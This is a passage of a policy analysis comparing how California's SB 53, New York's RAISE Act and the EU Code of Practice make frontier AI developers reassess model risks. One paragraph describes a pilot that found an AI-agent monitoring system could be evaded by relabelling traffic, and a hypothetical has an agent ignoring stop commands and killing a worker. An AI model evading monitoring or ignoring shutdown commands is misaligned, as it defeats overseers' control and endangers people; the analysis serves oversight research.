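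Even a vague sentence carries some legal risk, because a large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its framework. If a framework includes the third sentence but the team that investigates misuse never shares its findings with the team that assesses risk, the sentence is probably false, and publishing it may itself be a violation.

Companies write much of their frameworks in the present tense ("we test models before release"). The statutes require developers to describe what they do and then to comply with the document, and the compliance requirement would achieve very little if descriptions did not count. A company would therefore have a weak argument that such statements only describe current practice and promise nothing about the future.

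Only one of the ten subjects that a framework must cover mentions triggers. It concerns "any criteria that trigger updates" to the framework itself, so a trigger for reassessing a model is more likely to appear under another subject, such as capability thresholds, incident response or internal use. The framework must also cover the internal governance that ensures the company follows its own procedures. Details of who tells the risk assessors about misuse would probably appear there.

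A developer may not want to publish an exact trigger for reassessing its safeguards, such as 2% of dangerous requests getting through, because attackers would learn something about how the company monitors them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both allow redactions to protect public safety, cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The company presumably still has to follow a redacted trigger, since it remains part of the framework, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

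### "Approaches" and "in detail"

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. An approach can be quite general, so a company that writes that it revisits its framework as technology and risks change has arguably described one. Handling a subject suggests a procedure, so a New York framework should probably explain who can propose an update, what evidence they consider and who approves it. Even a developer without fixed criteria for updates would have to explain in detail how it decides when to make one.

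A company can therefore violate New York's law by publishing a vague framework, even if it keeps every promise in it, because the law requires enough detail. A California prosecutor could bring the same complaint only if the framework described no approach at all.

The extra detail should also give the state more to enforce, though this depends on what the detail covers. A developer could write four pages about the committee that considers reports of misuse, listing its members and the factors they weigh, without ever requiring it to order a reassessment. The state could then penalise the developer for failing to convene the committee, but not if the committee met and decided against a reassessment.

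If a company publishes a single framework for both states, which would be simpler than maintaining two, the detail it adds for New York in January 2027 also becomes enforceable in California. Illinois will add a third set of framework rules through SB 315, which METR says will take effect on 1 January 2028, together with a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor will check whether the company followed the required procedures, including its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A promise to reassess within 30 days will be much easier to audit than a promise to reassess "where appropriate".

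California may still ask for more detailed frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

### Voluntary policies and statutory frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain a voluntary safety policy alongside a separate framework for regulators, so it matters which document contains a promise.

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI also has a voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it called the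 foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the new framework (OpenAI, 2026).

A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy has probably not violated its SB 53 framework. An attorney general could argue with some force that the policy is also a framework, whatever the company calls it, because it fits the statute's definition of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. But SB 53 requires each large developer to publish *a* framework covering ten listed subjects, and if the company has designated a document that covers them all, a court would probably accept that choice. Treating every voluntary policy as binding would also discourage companies from writing them.

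The ban on misleading statements applies to both kinds of document, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to comply. A company that promises a yearly reassessment and intends to do it has not made a false statement if it later changes its mind.

Anthropic says it has two documents because its voluntary policy should reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. Neither company mentions that having two documents also gives a developer a reason to put careful wording in the one the state can enforce and ambitious wording in the other, since a precise promise is safer for the company where the state cannot enforce it. This does not show that either company has done so.

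A statutory framework can also contain commitments that the statute does not require. OpenAI's covers harmful manipulation, which is one of the four risks in the EU Code but not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. If OpenAI broke a commitment about detecting influence operations, California could argue that the commitment was binding because OpenAI had named the whole document as its framework. OpenAI could answer, probably with the better argument, that SB 53 defines a framework by reference to catastrophic risk, so the passages on manipulation are there only for European purposes.

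### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, with the risk-assessment chapter of OpenAI's statutory framework.

| Subject | Anthropic's voluntary policy | OpenAI's risk-assessment chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A Risk Report every 3–6 months | Evaluations before deployment; assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" |
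| Capability gain | Extra analysis when Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model | Evaluations to show whether a model has reached a new risk tier |
| Incidents | No separate trigger | Investigations feed into risk assessments "if applicable" |
| Detected misuse | No separate trigger | Monitoring helps to show whether a model needs more safeguards |
| Outside research | No separate trigger | One of the sources for risk assessments |

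Anthropic has made the firmer promise about timing. Each Risk Report covers every model the company has publicly deployed, so even a model that has not changed for a year is reassessed. The report must present evidence about each model's capabilities, describe the safeguards and discuss how well they work. However, missing the deadline would violate SB 53 only if Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework contained the same promise.

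Anthropic's voluntary policy covers misuse, and it mentions threat intelligence (research into what attackers are doing) and rewards for outsiders who report flaws as ways to discover techniques for getting around safeguards. But only two events require an extra analysis between Risk Reports, and both concern new or riskier models. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. The other is a finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis.

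Months may therefore pass before a Risk Report covers newly discovered misuse. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, and need not fully cover anything later. Suppose one report is due on 1 February and describes the situation on 2 January. If Anthropic discovered serious misuse on 5 January, it could leave it for the next report, which might not appear until 1 August. The policy allows the company to act sooner, and it probably would in a serious case, but it has not promised to publish a new analysis.

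OpenAI commits itself to less, although it mentions more sources of evidence. Its risk assessments draw on monitoring after release, outside research and investigations of serious incidents, but these sources do not determine when an assessment takes place. If OpenAI learned of serious misuse, the chapter would support using that knowledge in the next assessment, but it does not clearly require the company to begin one.

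Misuse could also matter by showing that OpenAI had placed a model in the wrong tier of cyber risk. The framework puts a model in the second of three tiers if, for example, it can automate entire attacks "against reasonably hardened targets". If criminals used a first-tier model in this way, they would show that its classification was wrong. OpenAI's chapter commits the company to tailoring its safeguards to a model's capability "as appropriate", which it could hardly do while relying on a classification it knew to be mistaken. That is a good argument for reassessing at least the cyber risk, although the company could reply that it had already strengthened the safeguards without needing a formal assessment.

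OpenAI has made firmer commitments about incidents. Under its framework, investigations include finding an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and OpenAI promises to then fix the cause. SB 53 itself does not require developers to establish the cause of an incident, but because OpenAI's framework does, failing to look for the cause of a critical safety incident could be a breach. A retrospective to record lessons is optional, since OpenAI "may" conduct one "if needed".

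The framework also adopts an idea from the EU Code. OpenAI documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The Code requires a reassessment when one of those conditions occurs. In this passage of its American framework, OpenAI commits to recording the conditions but doesn't specify what it will do if they occur. California could probably penalise OpenAI for failing to record them, but it would have more trouble penalising the company for ignoring them afterwards.

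Promises about timing are common elsewhere in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies and predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, lists among the features these policies share timelines for testing before deployment, during training and after deployment, and an intention to update the policy periodically. A timeline for testing after release is useful, but it does not cover what the company should do when misuse comes to light between tests.

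The European rules fill some of these gaps for most large developers, because signatories to the Code must reassess a model whose risk justification fails, even if their American frameworks don't require it. Meta has not signed the Code, so its own framework matters more.

### Deciding that a model is substantially modified

Each large developer sets its own criterion for a substantial modification. Older and newer versions of Anthropic's policy illustrate two possible criteria, although Anthropic wrote them to schedule its own assessments, not to define substantial modifications.

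From October 2024 the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute measures both the amount of computation and how efficiently the developer uses it. If a developer doubles its training computation and finds methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Such a criterion is easy to check and hard to dispute. A big new training run would meet it, but a developer could connect a released model to a web browser or loosen its biology filter without changing effective compute.

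Under version 3.4, the test is instead whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than all those for which Anthropic has publicly analysed the relevant risks. This test could cover the web browser if the browser lets the model do dangerous things it could not do before. It also works sensibly for a series of small updates, because each new model is compared with those Anthropic has analysed, not just with the previous release. It would still not cover the loosened filter, which makes a model more dangerous to the public without making it more capable.

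To cover all these cases, a developer could use as its criterion whether a change makes any important statement in its last transparency report inaccurate. Adding the web browser would count if the report had described a text-only model, as would changing the filter if the report had relied on it in summarising the biological risk. But this criterion requires more judgement, and it gives companies an incentive to write vague transparency reports, which few changes could make inaccurate.

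Even a clear criterion does little for reassessment if the framework then lets the company summarise its old results in the new transparency report.

### Changing a trigger

A developer can change its triggers by changing its framework. Under both statutes, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It does not need the state's approval, and the public may learn of the change only after it is made.

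Suppose a company promises in its framework to reassess its model within 30 days of confirming that attackers used it against critical infrastructure. The company removes this promise on 20 February 2027 and confirms such an attack on 1 March. It no longer has to reassess the model, and it has until 22 March to publish the new framework. For up to three weeks after confirming the attack, it could leave the old framework on its website, and readers could believe that a reassessment was under way.

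The company would be in a weaker position if it confirmed the attack on 1 March and removed the promise on 10 March. It could argue that by 31 March, when the assessment was due, its framework no longer required one. The state could reply that the duty arose on 1 March and that a company cannot cancel a duty it already owes. The state should win, because otherwise a company could escape any promise by deleting it before the deadline. But neither statute expressly addresses this.

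A change to Anthropic's voluntary policy is an example of such a modification. The first version required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) justified the extension by saying that the extra days had produced better evaluations and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

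If a statutory framework had contained the three-month promise, the delay would have been a violation, though surely a minor one. Extending the interval would not have excused the delay, but it would have doubled the time allowed for every later assessment. Doubling an interval is almost certainly a material modification, so Anthropic would have had to publish the change with a justification. The explanation it gave would have been enough, because SB 53 sets no standard for how good a justification must be.

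Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) explained its reasoning in an announcement the same day. That would have satisfied the 30-day rule, which requires a developer to explain a change but leaves the decision to the developer, though the rule did not apply to a voluntary policy.

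Changes in definitions can matter as much as changes in intervals. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice more in 2026:

- In April it specified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities overall, and not a doubling of researchers' productivity.
- In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools.

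The July change made the threshold harder to meet as Anthropic's models were getting close to it. It also affects outside scrutiny, because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on that model. Anthropic said the threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had proved difficult to define. That explanation is plausible, though a suspicious reader could think Anthropic changed the threshold so that its models would not cross it.

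The statutory frameworks may be changing too. Anthropic now lists harmful manipulation among the risks its compliance framework covers, but its December 2025 announcement did not list it. That suggests a revision, though the announcement may have left it out. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* records that in late September the company was also working on a framework for documenting safety before it continues any major reinforcement-learning run. New rules in a voluntary policy do not start the 30-day period by themselves. But if they change practices that the statutory framework also describes, OpenAI has to revise that framework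 too, or its published description will be inaccurate.

### Whether developers should be free to change their triggers

One argument for letting companies set their own triggers is that AI changes quickly. A legislature that wrote a fixed list in 2025 might have included a rise in training computation but missed agents that break out of test environments. Ziosi describes SB 53 as trusting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own practices while public bodies verify their claims. Anthropic's three-month interval also shows that a precise rule can make assessments worse if staff rush to meet a deadline.

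Flexibility may also lead companies to promise more, because a company that could never withdraw an unworkable promise would make weaker ones. A public justification gives journalists, customers and employees something to object to. Anthropic made this argument when it introduced its compliance framework, writing that under SB 53 such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

But a company can still openly abandon these triggers. A trigger is most useful when a reassessment would be expensive or would delay a product, which is also when the company has most reason to remove it. Anthropic's argument about competition also applies here. If one developer drops its promise to reassess after misuse, its rivals can cite that as a reason to drop theirs, and each will have a justification it can publish.

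Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company kept the promises it did not withdraw. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This is a particular problem when misuse is the trigger, because often only the company knows the misuse took place.

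On balance, developers should be able to change their triggers, but the statutes give them too much freedom over when a change takes effect. Legislators could require companies to publish a change before it takes effect and to keep applying the old triggers to anything that has already happened. The first requirement would add little burden. Anthropic already promises to publish each new version of its voluntary policy on or before the day it takes effect.

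Neither reform would help with a framework that never contained a misuse trigger. A developer that has promised only to consider misuse "as appropriate" has no trigger to withdraw, so it has no reason to use the 30-day rule. Closing that gap would require a statutory minimum, such as a duty to reassess when misuse shows that an important safeguard works much less well than the last assessment assumed. Companies could still choose their own tests and add stricter triggers, but they could no longer avoid the duty by leaving it out of their frameworks.

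## Fixed schedules and event triggers compared

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require yearly reviews and quarterly summaries even if a developer's American framework doesn't address reassessing a model after misuse. The Code requires signatories to update some Model Reports every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. Of these requirements, only the Code's six-month update requires a full reassessment of a model, and it has three exceptions. This limits how far fixed schedules can make up for a missing trigger.

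### The fixed periods

| Rules | What the developer must do | How often | Full reassessment of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Update the Model Report for its most capable models | Every 6 months, with three exceptions | Yes |
| The Code | Assess its framework | Every 12 months, or sooner on certain grounds | No |
| The Code | Run lighter evaluations | At points it chooses, which may be dates | No |
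| The Code | Check which people and software have access to unreleased weights | Every 6 months | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Review its framework | Once a year | No |
| SB 53 | Summarise any assessments of internal-use risk | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies | No |
| RAISE Act | Summarise any assessments of internal-use risk | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to | No |
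| RAISE Act | Renew its disclosure statement | Every 2 years, or sooner if certain facts change | No |

The table leaves out deadlines that run from an event, such as the 30-day limit for publishing a changed framework. It also leaves out the states' own yearly reports on critical safety incidents, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York and require no new work from developers.

The Code counts the 12 months for a framework assessment from the day the signatory places "the model" on the market, but it doesn't specify which model if a company has several. Counting from the first model the framework covers makes more sense, because if every release restarted the period, a company that released a model every few months would never reach the deadline.

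The American statutes require developers to review their frameworks "at least once per year", which may allow almost two years between reviews. If "year" means a calendar year, a company could review its framework in the first week of January 2027 and next in the last week of December 2028. A court would probably read the phrase as allowing no more than 12 months between reviews, but neither legislature wrote that limit into its statute.

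In New York, developers must submit internal-use summaries every three months unless the state's office agrees to another schedule. In California, they can set a different schedule by notifying the state in writing. Yearly reports might be reasonable for a company that hardly uses its own models, but a company that relies on them for its research would have trouble defending that schedule in either state. In California, though, someone would have to challenge the schedule after the company had set it. Because the same few large companies will report to both states, New York's decisions may in effect set the timetable for both.

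According to the New York State Senate bill, the disclosure statement New York requires every two years contains the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three people the state can contact. It does not cover risk. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

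### Exceptions to the six-month update

The six-month rule covers models that are "amongst" a signatory's most capable on the market. The Code compares only the signatory's own models, so a small signatory's best model is covered even if competitors have much better ones. The Code does not specify how many models are included. As a signatory releases better models, an older one eventually drops out of the schedule, even if millions of people still use it. The signatory then has to reassess that model only under the general test, when there are grounds to doubt the reasons for accepting its risks.

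A signatory can also skip the update for one of its most capable models if:

1. the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the AI Office last received the Model Report or an update;
2. the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month; or
3. the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

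The exception for unchanged models depends only on the model, not on how people use it. In the general test, Samwald and colleagues list material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances as one ground for an update, and material changes in use or integrations as another. The exception mentions capabilities, propensities and affordances but not use.

The word "affordances" probably doesn't cover how a model is used. A signatory might argue that it does, because an appendix lists the number of users, and the number and motivation of malicious actors, under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". But these fit better among the "other" sources, and if affordances included use, the separate ground for changed use would be almost redundant.

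A developer can therefore skip the six-month review if it has neither retrained the model nor given it new tools, even if criminals have started using the model in large numbers. It would still have to reassess the model if it knew about the misuse and the misuse undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. The exception does harm when the developer doesn't know about the misuse, because a scheduled review might have uncovered it. Signatories can also skip the review when researchers have published a better test or another company's similar model has caused an incident.

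A smaller flaw in the wording is that it refers to capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances that have not changed, so a very literal reader could claim the exception when only one of the three had stayed the same. This reading would exempt a model that had become far better at hacking but was no more inclined to deceive people. The Code's recitals call for a purposive interpretation, which should rule it out.

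The exception for an imminent successor spares companies from writing two long reports within weeks of each other, but it relies on planned release dates, which can change. If a company skips an update due on 15 July because it expects to release a better model on 10 August, then postpones the launch until October, the update is overdue. The Code does not specify how quickly the company must then complete it. If the launch goes ahead as planned, the older model may drop out of the schedule without a final review. A signatory that released a clearly better model every six and a half months might never have to make a scheduled update.

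The exception for similarly safe models matters less for leading developers, because their best models usually outscore any model they could use as a reference.

### A calendar for one model

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code releases its most capable model on 15 January 2027. The developer last reviewed its American framework on 1 December 2026, and that framework includes no commitment to reassess risks after misuse. It reports on internal use every three months, counting from 1 January. On 1 March, its monitoring team discovers that people have been bypassing the model's cyber safeguards far more often than the developer assumed in its Model Report. No one has been harmed yet.

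| Date | The Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | AI Office has the Model Report, based on a full assessment | Transparency report is on the website |
| 1 March | Developer has grounds to reassess and a "reasonable amount of time" to finish | Nothing due |
| 1 April | Reassessment under way | Summary of internal-use assessments |
| 16 April | Developer finishes and approves the updated Model Report | Nothing due |
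| 23 April | Last day to give the AI Office the update | Nothing due |
| 1 July and 1 October | Nothing due | Summaries of internal-use assessments |
| 23 October | Next six-month update, unless an exception applies | Nothing due |
| 1 December | Nothing due | Framework review |
| 15 January 2028 | Framework assessment | Nothing due |
| 1 January 2029 | Nothing due | New York disclosure statement, if filed on 1 January 2027 |

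The 16 April date is an assumption, because the Code does not specify a number of days. It gives the developer almost seven weeks, enough for the 20 business days most evaluations need and for writing up the results. The next update is due on 23 October, rather than 15 July, because "at least every six months" most naturally means that no more than six months may pass between reports. An unscheduled update therefore restarts the six-month period.

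Under the Code, the discovery leads to a reassessment in April. Under the American statutes, the developer's next required review of anything connected with the misuse is on 1 December, nine months after the discovery, and it covers only the developer's framework. The summaries in April, July and October cover the developer's own use of the model, so the developer need not mention in them what outsiders did with it.

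The European result depends on the monitoring team detecting the misuse. If the team had missed it and nobody else had reported it, the developer would have had no reason to reassess before 15 July, 136 days after 1 March. It could have skipped that date too, because the model had not changed. The framework assessment would have been due next, on 15 January 2028, 320 days after 1 March. The developer could complete it without testing the model.

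If the developer had given the model a minor new tool in June, it could no longer have relied on the exception for unchanged models and would have had to complete a full assessment by 15 July. The scheduled review might then have uncovered the misuse, but only because the developer had made an unrelated change.

### The case for fixed reviews

One advantage of fixed reviews is that they take place even if nobody has noticed or admitted a problem. There is some evidence that such reviews find problems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, as a pilot rather than in response to an incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's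 programming tool, so changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic and avoid the monitoring entirely. A flaw like this also makes event triggers less reliable, because the developer never sees the evidence that should prompt a reassessment.

The objection is that METR's pilot was a fresh attack by an outsider, while a scheduled reassessment may simply repeat the previous one. The Code lets signatories reuse any parts of the last assessment that are still appropriate, and staff who have noticed nothing wrong will tend to think most of them are.

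That is a good reason to set a minimum amount of new testing, but even a routine review has some value because the developer has to re-examine the monitoring data and decide again whether to accept each risk. This helps most with slow changes. If a model's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests in January and half a percentage point less each month, no single monthly drop looks alarming, but by July they stop only 96%. A comparison with the January assessment would reveal the decline. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators can use repeated assessments to test whether a developer has fixed earlier weaknesses.

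The other argument for fixed reviews is that outsiders can check whether they happened. If a Model Report is due on 15 July, the AI Office will know on 16 July whether it has arrived. With an event trigger, nobody outside the company knows when to expect a report.

For most of the fixed periods, however, outsiders cannot tell whether a company met the deadline. The American statutes require a company to republish its framework only if it has materially modified it, so a company that reviews its framework and changes nothing looks the same from outside as one that forgot the review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance applies even to this simple deadline. Signatories to the Code must send the AI Office any update to their framework, but not the assessment behind it. They also do not have to say when they are relying on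 an exception to the six-month update, so if no report arrives on 15 July, the AI Office cannot tell whether the model is unchanged or the signatory missed the deadline.

Regulators could easily close these gaps by asking for a short dated statement that the company had reviewed its framework and found no need to change it, or had skipped a Model Report update because the model was the same. This would not show that the review was good, but a company that had not done one would have to lie in writing to claim it had.

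Outsiders can more easily check whether an assessment was done on time than whether it was done well, but a fixed date also lets companies prepare. Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to select documents and influence how its staff behave. They discuss unannounced visits, which inspectors already use for nuclear safeguards, drug factories and restaurants. Advance notice is a more serious problem for outside inspections than for a developer's own reassessments, which involve no visiting inspectors.

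### The case for event triggers

A developer that reassesses its model when evidence arrives can act sooner than one that follows a fixed schedule. In the calendar above, the reassessment after the discovery ends three months before a fixed schedule could first have required one. Financial regulators also use event triggers. In September 2026 Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reported that a top New York regulator had told banks and insurers that they may need to update their risk assessments when powerful AI models are launched. A New York bank may therefore have to reconsider its cyber risk because of a new model, even though the RAISE Act places no direct duty on the model's developer to reassess it after release.

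However, an event trigger works only if someone sees the evidence and recognises what it means. Charnock and colleagues note that many triggers are visible only inside the company and that some, such as a serious incident, may come after the harm. A review that starts with an emergency can also be rushed. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days at OpenAI but needed six. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

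Some of these problems come from choosing triggers that occur too late. Charnock and colleagues suggest several that can come before any harm, including major gains in capability, more computation or tools, changes to monitoring or agents' permissions, and evidence that a safety control has failed. Misuse that a developer detects early should also be a trigger. Signing access agreements in advance would also let outside evaluators start sooner. These measures only help if the company sees the evidence, so the Code's monitoring duties matter as much as its list of grounds for reassessment.

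Event triggers should also avoid needless repeat assessments. A full assessment takes weeks of skilled work, and repeating it for a model that nobody has changed or misused may produce the same findings, using time that staff could have spent testing the next model.

But frontier AI changes quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models on unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. A score of 100% means that a model completes every level at least as efficiently as people seeing it for the first time. The table shows how scores on the standard setup rose within five months.

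| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |

The March and July figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The August score is from Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A company that reviewed its framework at the end of March could have waited until March 2027 for its next review, and the whole rise would have fallen between the two. The benchmark does not measure hacking or weapons knowledge, so it does not show that the danger grew at the same rate. But any forecast of when models would reach the next risk tier would have needed rechecking long before March 2027.

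A supporter of event triggers could answer that these were different models. Developers already have to assess each new model before release, and retesting a March model in August would only have shown that it had not changed.

That answer leaves out how much better people can become at using an unchanged model. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, a program that organises a model's work. It makes the model write down each game's rules as code, test them and use them to plan. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without the harness and 95.35% with it, using the same weights. Some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the harness gave the model a second try at games that went badly and its designers could study the public games in advance. Four Signals reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100%, in an agent system made by Nvidia.

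If a harness raised scores on a hacking test this much, a signatory would have grounds to reassess its model, as it would with any much better way of drawing out a model's abilities. But a signatory that had not heard of the harness could treat the model as unchanged and skip the six-month update. Repeating the assessment would be useful in that case. The argument against repeating assessments is stronger for older and weaker models, which the six-month rule already mostly excludes.

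### Combining the two

A rough calculation shows what a developer gains by using both fixed schedules and event triggers. Suppose that problems arise at random times, that monitoring detects 70% of them after two weeks and never detects the rest, and that a scheduled review finds every problem that exists on the day of the review. These figures are invented, and the assumption about scheduled reviews is generous.

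| Design | Problems found | Average time until found |
|---|---|---|
| Event triggers only | 70% | 2 weeks |
| Review every six months only | 100% | 13 weeks |
| Both | 100% | About 5 weeks |

The last average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 13 = 5.3 weeks. With yearly reviews, it would be about nine weeks. If the developer can skip the scheduled review because its model has not changed, it never finds 30% of the problems, the same as with event triggers alone.

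Apart from this exception, the Code combines fixed schedules and event triggers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some general risk management standards also combine the two, emphasising both ongoing monitoring and periodic review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment in one company's framework that risk assessments are "periodically reviewed, and repeated if pre-defined thresholds are met".

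Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. It is for independent evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to employees', and it focuses on how the company uses its own models. As an interim arrangement, they propose reviews at regular intervals, with extra reviews after events that the company and the evaluators have agreed on in advance. The company would have to tell the evaluators when one of these events occurred, and the two would then decide whether a new review was needed and what it should cover. After an incident, for example, the evaluators might examine only the safeguards that failed.

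They are less enthusiastic about reviews that a company arranges whenever it likes. These are easy to set up and useful for trying out new methods, but a company may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects a good result.

Charnock and colleagues mainly recommend continuous assessment by permanently embedded evaluators, which they think the pace of AI progress probably already justifies. They recommend periodic reviews only where this is not yet feasible. They compare continuous assessment to the oversight of nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and of the largest American banks, where examiners have a continuous presence. Serious incidents and material changes would still prompt targeted investigations. The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter, so the public would know when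 to expect one. Continuous assessment requires more staff and security, and evaluators who spend years inside a company may lose some of their independence. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues from outside the company review the findings periodically.

This proposal could complement a developer's own reassessment after customers misuse its model, but would not replace it. If the evaluators' quarterly reports came out at about the same time as the internal-use summaries that California and New York already require, the states could compare the developer's account with an independent one.

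Choosing the interval is harder. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. A fixed period has the same problem, since six months might be reasonable in 2027 but far too long a year later. New York's arrangement for internal-use summaries partly solves this. The office can refuse a longer interval that no longer suits the technology, but it cannot impose one shorter than three months under that provision.

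Modest changes could improve both sets of rules. The Code could limit its exception for unchanged models to those whose use has not materially changed either. A signatory would then have to examine its monitoring data before claiming the exception, which would be a small scheduled review. In the United States, a rule for risk assessments could borrow the structure of New York's disclosure statement, which a developer must renew every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement materially changes. The rule could set a shorter period and include serious misuse in its list of events.

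## Who decides that a trigger has been met

Under all three regimes, the developer is the first to decide whether an event has triggered a duty. It holds most of the evidence, but it also pays for any reassessment, so it has a reason to conclude that no trigger has been met. Much therefore depends on how much a developer must know before a duty applies, and on whether anyone outside the company can show that its decision was wrong.

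### Facts the developer did not look for

The three regimes differ in how much a developer must know before it has to act. The Code's test for reassessment is "reasonable grounds to believe". In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. In New York, it has 72 hours, counted at the latest from when it has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The two American standards apply to reporting, but a company whose framework promises a reassessment after an incident will usually have to make the same judgement.

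Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent escapes its user's control and keeps a factory machine running, killing a worker. The developer learns what happened in stages. The death is a serious incident in the EU and a critical safety incident in California and New York.

| Date | What happens | Standard probably met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company's servers record the agent ignoring commands to stop, but nobody reads the logs | None clearly |
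| 10 March | A support worker reads an email from the victim's family, with screenshots of the ignored commands | The Code and New York |
| 20 March | An engineer reads the logs and tells managers what the agent did | California |
| 5 April | The company's lawyers conclude that the death is a critical safety incident | California, on the reading that suits the company |

The report to New York is due by 13 March. The report to California is due by 4 April, or by 20 April if the company is right that only its lawyers can "discover" an incident.

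The email is enough under the Code and probably in New York, even though nobody at the company went looking for it. Both standards depend on what a reasonable person would conclude from the facts, so it doesn't matter that the support worker failed to see their importance. New York also requires the developer to have learned the facts. A company learns things through its staff, so an email that an employee has read probably counts, but one stuck in a spam filter does not. "Discovering" is a less demanding standard for the company, because it suggests that someone there has understood what happened.

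Unread logs are harder to classify. A signatory to the Code arguably has reasonable grounds on 1 March, since the evidence is on its own servers and it has a duty to monitor the model. But the period for finishing the reassessment starts when the signatory becomes aware of those grounds. In California and New York, the logs probably have no effect until someone reads them.

### The incentive to monitor less

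Neither American statute expressly requires developers to monitor how customers use a released model. A developer that monitors carefully will find more problems, and each one may oblige it to file a report, act on a promise in its framework or stop repeating a public claim. It may avoid these obligations by not monitoring. New York's "reasonable belief" standard does not prevent this, because a company cannot form a reasonable belief from facts it never gathered.

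Some parts of the statutes work against this incentive. A large developer that describes a monitoring system in its framework has to keep running it. The statutes also ban misleading statements. If a company cuts its monitoring team and then announces that it has found no serious misuse, the announcement is literally true but probably misleading.

A court might also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. If a California court applied this test to "discovering", it would cover a manager who orders staff not to open a folder of complaints, but not the more likely problem of a company that simply buys a cheap monitoring system.

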